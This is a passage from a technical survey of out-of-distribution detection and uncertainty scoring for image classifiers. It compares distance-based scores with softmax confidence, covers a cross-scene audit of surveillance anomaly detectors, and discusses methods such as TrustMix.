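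Tuning on OOD data inflates results more directly. Lee and colleagues reached an AUROC of 99.14% on images of house numbers with a Mahalanobis detector tuned on such images. *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks* (Ji, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) tested a version of this detector without using OOD data to prepare any method. Its AUROC on house numbers was 80.6% with one CIFAR-10 network and 46.2% with another, while softmax confidence scored 85.0% and 85.8%. These networks differed from those Lee and colleagues used, so tuning may not explain the whole gap.

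Choosing the setting with the highest measured AUROC overstates performance, even when all the settings are equally good. If someone tries twenty settings, and their measured AUROCs vary independently by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best result will be about 1.9 points too high on average. Using a separate collection of OOD images for the final test removes this bias, but only if those images differ from the tuning images as much as real OOD inputs would.

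### Why softmax confidence is hard to beat

Pearce and colleagues noted in 2021 that plain softmax confidence reaches AUROCs of 75% to 99% across image datasets and architectures, and that methods designed to improve on it typically add only 1 to 5 points. Softmax confidence remains competitive in several of the newer tests above.

Softmax confidence detects an OOD input only if its features fall near a boundary between classes, while a density score can detect any input whose features fall outside the training clusters. Pearce and colleagues found that ordinary training reduces the large advantage this should give the density score, because the network spreads the weight vectors of its output layer evenly in different directions. This leaves a wide region of low confidence between the classes, where the weak activations that unfamiliar images tend to produce often land.

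They tested this explanation by training a small digit classifier with its output weights fixed in different arrangements, and used images of clothing as the OOD inputs.

| Output weights | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Learned as usual | 99.5% | 98.6% |
| Fixed, evenly spread | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| Fixed, three uneven arrangements | 99.2% to 99.5% | 69.5% to 73.6% |

The uneven arrangements hardly affected accuracy but lowered the AUROC by 25 points or more. Two networks with similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly as OOD detectors, which is one reason benchmark rankings change from one network to another. The experiment used only three digits, so it does not show how large the effect is with a thousand classes.

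### An audit of surveillance features

Benchmarks usually take the normal training and test images from the same source. In *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, Rashidi (2026) examined how surveillance detectors perform when these images come from different sources. The detectors are trained on footage of ordinary activity and should give high scores to frames showing something unusual, such as a cyclist on a footpath.

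Rashidi used four public video datasets and four pretrained networks with fixed weights: CLIP, DINOv2, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0. Each detector stored the feature vectors of normal frames from one dataset and scored new frames by their average cosine distance to the five nearest stored vectors. He tested each detector on its own dataset and on the other three. He then repeated the test on three of the datasets with a Mahalanobis distance to a single Gaussian, to find out whether the choice of distance mattered.

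| AUROC, in % | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| k-NN distance | 70.7 | 50.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 70.4 | 49.7 |

Both distances became no better than guessing. Since one depends on a few nearby frames and the other on the overall shape of the data, the failure of both suggests that a different distance would not have helped. Rashidi concludes that the problem is the features, which mainly describe how a particular scene looks.

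The features gave AUROCs around 70% when the normal frames came from the same dataset, so they contain some information about unusual events and cannot be the whole problem. But the detector needs normal frames from the place being monitored to use that information. In a new scene, every frame may be far from the stored ones because the pavement and buildings are different. A cyclist who fills a small part of the picture then adds little to the distance. Rashidi suggests updating the stored frames with a short recording from the new camera, but he did not test this.

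Some pairs of datasets also differed widely from the averages. With DINOv2 features, a detector built on the ShanghaiTech dataset scored 71.4% on the Ped2 dataset, higher than the 62.5% that the Avenue detector scored on its own scene. Other pairs scored as low as 34%. Rashidi reports that DINOv2 was the best network on familiar scenes but that its score dropped the most on new ones. All four networks averaged between 49% and 51% on new scenes, so DINOv2's larger drop is mostly due to its higher score on familiar scenes.

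At a threshold that catches 90% of unusual frames, the detectors raised a median of 26,406 false alarms per hour on familiar scenes and 32,456 on new ones. At ten frames per second, an hour has 36,000 frames, so on new scenes the detectors flagged about 90% of normal frames, as random guessing would. Real systems could combine alarms from neighbouring frames, and detectors that analyse movement might do better, but Rashidi tested neither. He also points out that an unusual event need not be dangerous, so even a perfect detector of unusual frames would flag some events that pose no threat.

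### Does distance predict mistakes?

A system that sends doubtful predictions to a person must detect wrong predictions, whatever the source of the input. Researchers test this ability by discarding the predictions with the worst uncertainty scores and measuring the accuracy of the rest. The share they keep is called the coverage.

Kazanskii and Kasianov's method, Embedding Density, accepts a prediction if at least N training images lie within cosine distance L of the input. It measures these distances in the features of a separate network, and DINOv2 gave the best results for nearly all classifiers. Kazanskii and Kasianov tuned N and L on three quarters of ImageNet-V2 and tested the method on the remaining quarter and on ObjectNet.

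The reported score is the average gain in accuracy, at coverages from 10% to 100%, divided by the largest possible gain. For the transformer DeiT-Base, the score was 0.45 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.21 on ObjectNet. The classifier's accuracy on all images was 69.6% on ImageNet-V2 and 26.9% on ObjectNet, so these scores correspond to average gains of roughly 14 and 16 percentage points. The ObjectNet score is uncertain because its standard deviation across three groups of classes was 0.15.

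These gains show that images with close neighbours in the training set are easier to classify, but without a softmax baseline for the accuracy gain, they do not show that distance is better than confidence. The score also comes from a separate network, so it cannot reflect what a particular classifier has failed to learn, except through the choice of N and L.

Ji and colleagues derived their score from a bound on the network's error. They record which ReLUs in the last ReLU layer are on and which are off for each input. Two inputs count as similar if few of these settings differ. The bound for an input with pattern h is

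E(h) + (1/P(h)) · √(log(2/δ) / (2N)).

E(h) is an average of the errors on training examples, weighted toward those with patterns similar to h. P(h) is the density of training examples around h, as a share of the total over all patterns. N is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. A pattern with few training examples nearby has a small P(h) and therefore a high bound.

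The theorem gives only loose support for the score. A layer of 512 ReLUs has 2^512 possible patterns, and their shares P(h) add up to 1, so most shares are tiny and the bound is far above any possible error rate. Ji and colleagues therefore use the bound's logarithm, and only to rank inputs. The proof also assumes the network was fixed before the data were drawn, although the network was trained on the same data.

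Discarding inputs with high bounds raised the accuracy of CIFAR-100 networks from 70–73% to 90–92%, averaged over thresholds. Discarding inputs with high softmax entropy worked about as well. The table gives the AUROC for telling wrong predictions from right ones on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images.

| AUROC for errors, in % | VGG16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 89.8 | 89.5 |
| Softmax entropy | 91.4 | 89.0 |
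| Error bound | 90.7 | 88.9 |
| Distance to the nearest class | 66.9 | 47.1 |

The bound outperformed entropy more clearly in detecting house numbers, with AUROCs of 88.6% and 91.5% on the two networks, compared with 86.9% and 85.8% for entropy. It also has the advantage of working for networks that output a number instead of class probabilities.

In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) made the most direct comparison between confidence and a centroid distance. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, rescaled each feature to the same overall spread, and measured the distance from an input to the centroid of its predicted class. He also trained a logistic regression to predict errors from softmax confidence, entropy and this distance together.

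| | AUROC for errors | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 92.3% | 8 |
| Softmax entropy | 92.3% | 8 |
| Confidence and entropy | 92.4% | 8 |
| Distance | 82.2% | 48 |
| All three | 88.1% | 34 |

Wrong predictions lay farther from the centroid on average, but adding the distance to the other scores made the ranking worse. Gogulapati suggests that the distance mostly repeats information in the confidence and otherwise adds noise. He also suspects that the logistic regression contributes to the problem because it is trained to estimate the probability of an error, not to rank inputs. The ranking worsened most among the most trusted predictions and barely changed at 90% coverage. This pattern is consistent with both explanations, but he tested neither.

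Gogulapati then chose thresholds that keep the error rate among accepted predictions below 5%. He calculated an upper limit on this rate from the number of errors among accepted calibration images, because a conformal p-value limits false alarms and cannot guarantee a low error rate. For example, one entropy threshold accepted 846 of 1,000 calibration images, and 15 of the accepted predictions were wrong, which gave an observed error rate of 1.8% and an upper limit of 4.0%. The limits are strict because they had to hold for all 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration size at once, with 95% confidence. They also depend on calibration images and future images being independent draws from the same source.

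With 1,000 calibration images, entropy accepted 84.8% of test images, the combination of all three scores 80.6%, and distance alone 62.0%. With 250 calibration images, entropy accepted 70.8%, but no threshold based on distance, alone or combined with the other scores, met the 5% limit. A threshold with no errors among its accepted images would still have had to accept at least 171 of the 250 to meet the limit, which is not possible when a score rates some wrong predictions as highly reliable.

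The negative result applies to a weak form of distance. The rescaling used the spread across all classes, so it reduced the influence of features that separate classes well. The score ignores correlations between features. It also ignores distances to other centroids, which the trust score would take into account. Each centroid averaged at least 86 images, so the problem is not a shortage of examples. Gogulapati also stresses that he trained one network once, on one dataset, and tested no shifted images, although the method's name suggests otherwise.

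| | Kazanskii and Kasianov | Ji and colleagues | Gogulapati |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Distance to nearest training images | Density of similar ReLU patterns and nearby errors | Distance to the predicted class's centroid |
| Features | A separate network's | The classifier's | The classifier's |
| Images for the error test | ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
| Compared with softmax scores | Not tested for accuracy gain | About equal | Clearly worse |

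The three results are compatible. Distance is related to errors, but on ordinary test images the classifier's own probabilities predict them at least as well. Distance is more likely to add information on shifted images, where confidence is less reliable. Embedding Density is the only one of the three methods whose accuracy gains come entirely from shifted images, so the comparison that would matter most is with a softmax baseline, which is missing.

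### Adjusting predictions instead of rejecting inputs

A system can also use distance to make its predictions more cautious without rejecting any inputs. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, mix the model's prediction with a fallback prediction:

p(y | x) = T(x) · p_model(y | x) + (1 − T(x)) · p_fallback(y | x).

The weight T(x) lies between 0 and 1 and falls towards 0 as the Mahalanobis distance grows. A small network uses held-out in-distribution data to learn how quickly T(x) should fall, so the method needs no OOD examples. This is possible because some in-distribution inputs are more unusual than others. Removing the most distant ones from the held-out data usually made predictions on OOD inputs much worse than removing the same number at random.

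For a model that predicts a number, the default fallback is a Gaussian with the mean and variance of the model's predictions on the training data. Suppose the model predicts 10 with a standard deviation of 1, the fallback predicts 2 with a standard deviation of 3, and T is 0.5. The mixture has a mean of 6 and a variance of

0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 9 + 0.5 · 0.5 · (10 − 2)² = 21,

or a standard deviation of about 4.6. The last term widens the prediction when the model and the fallback disagree. For classifiers, TrustMix applies the same idea to the logits.

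Among the tests on real data where a model predicts a number, the largest improvement was on photographs of faces. The table shows the negative log-likelihood, which heavily penalises confident wrong predictions. Lower values are better.

| | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.39 | 8.36 |
| Uncertainty multiplied by a constant | 0.36 | 7.63 |
| Uncertainty increased with distance | 0.34 | 2.12 |
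| TrustMix | 0.34 | 1.57 |

Most of the improvement on corrupted photographs comes from using the distance at all, since simply increasing the uncertainty with distance lowers the value to 2.12.

Results for classifiers were more modest. On heavily corrupted CIFAR-100 images, TrustMix reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 28.8 to 19.2 percentage points. This was statistically tied with the 22.5-point gap from temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant. On corrupted ImageNet images, a vision transformer's log-likelihood was slightly worse with TrustMix than without it.

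Ziomek and colleagues also measured how closely distance tracks the quality of the original model's predictions. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was positive in every test but ranged from 0.08 for a ship's engine power to 0.49 for faces. TrustMix still improved the engine predictions, at least as much on ordinary data as on OOD data, so some of its benefit there probably has little to do with distance from the training data.

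The method guarantees that the prediction approaches the fallback as the distance grows without limit. It cannot help if feature collapse keeps the distance small. A badly chosen fallback can also make predictions worse, which Ziomek and colleagues consider the method's main limitation.

### Whether OOD detection is the right question

These results bear on Li and colleagues' 2025 argument that OOD detectors measure the wrong thing, because neither feature distances nor output scores show whether an input comes from a different source. For example, a network that never learned to separate dogs from cats can give a dog the features of a cat.

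One reply is that the source does not matter. Ji and colleagues took this position in 2021, when they chose to predict unreliable outputs of any kind rather than detect OOD inputs for their own sake. This avoids the objection but removes much of the reason to use distances, since confidence predicts ordinary errors at least as well. It also does not help with the dog, whose label is wrong even though its features and the network's confidence look normal.

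Berger and colleagues describe a theoretical advantage of detectors that use the classifier's own features or outputs. A change in the data that does not affect the classifier does not affect the detector either, so it causes no needless alarm. This is useful when, for example, images come from a new camera but the predictions remain correct. It can be a drawback when the input belongs to a new class. If dogs are a new class and the classifier gives a dog the same "cat" output as a real cat, a detector that uses only that output cannot distinguish the wrong prediction from a correct one.

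A more practical defence is that an indirect measure can still be useful. Pearce and colleagues report AUROCs of 75% to 99% for softmax confidence, which would be impossible if unfamiliar images did not usually produce unusual activations. Li and colleagues' argument rules out a guarantee that such a measure will work, but it can still work on a particular kind of input. In the X-ray tests, however, softmax confidence fell to 45.8% and Mahalanobis distance to 52.6%, so success on one kind of input is weak evidence of success on another.

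Training a classifier to separate known inputs from OOD examples would address the source directly. However, the examples would have to resemble the OOD inputs that the system later receives, which is the difficulty distance scores were meant to avoid. Jeong and colleagues raised the same objection in few-shot learning.
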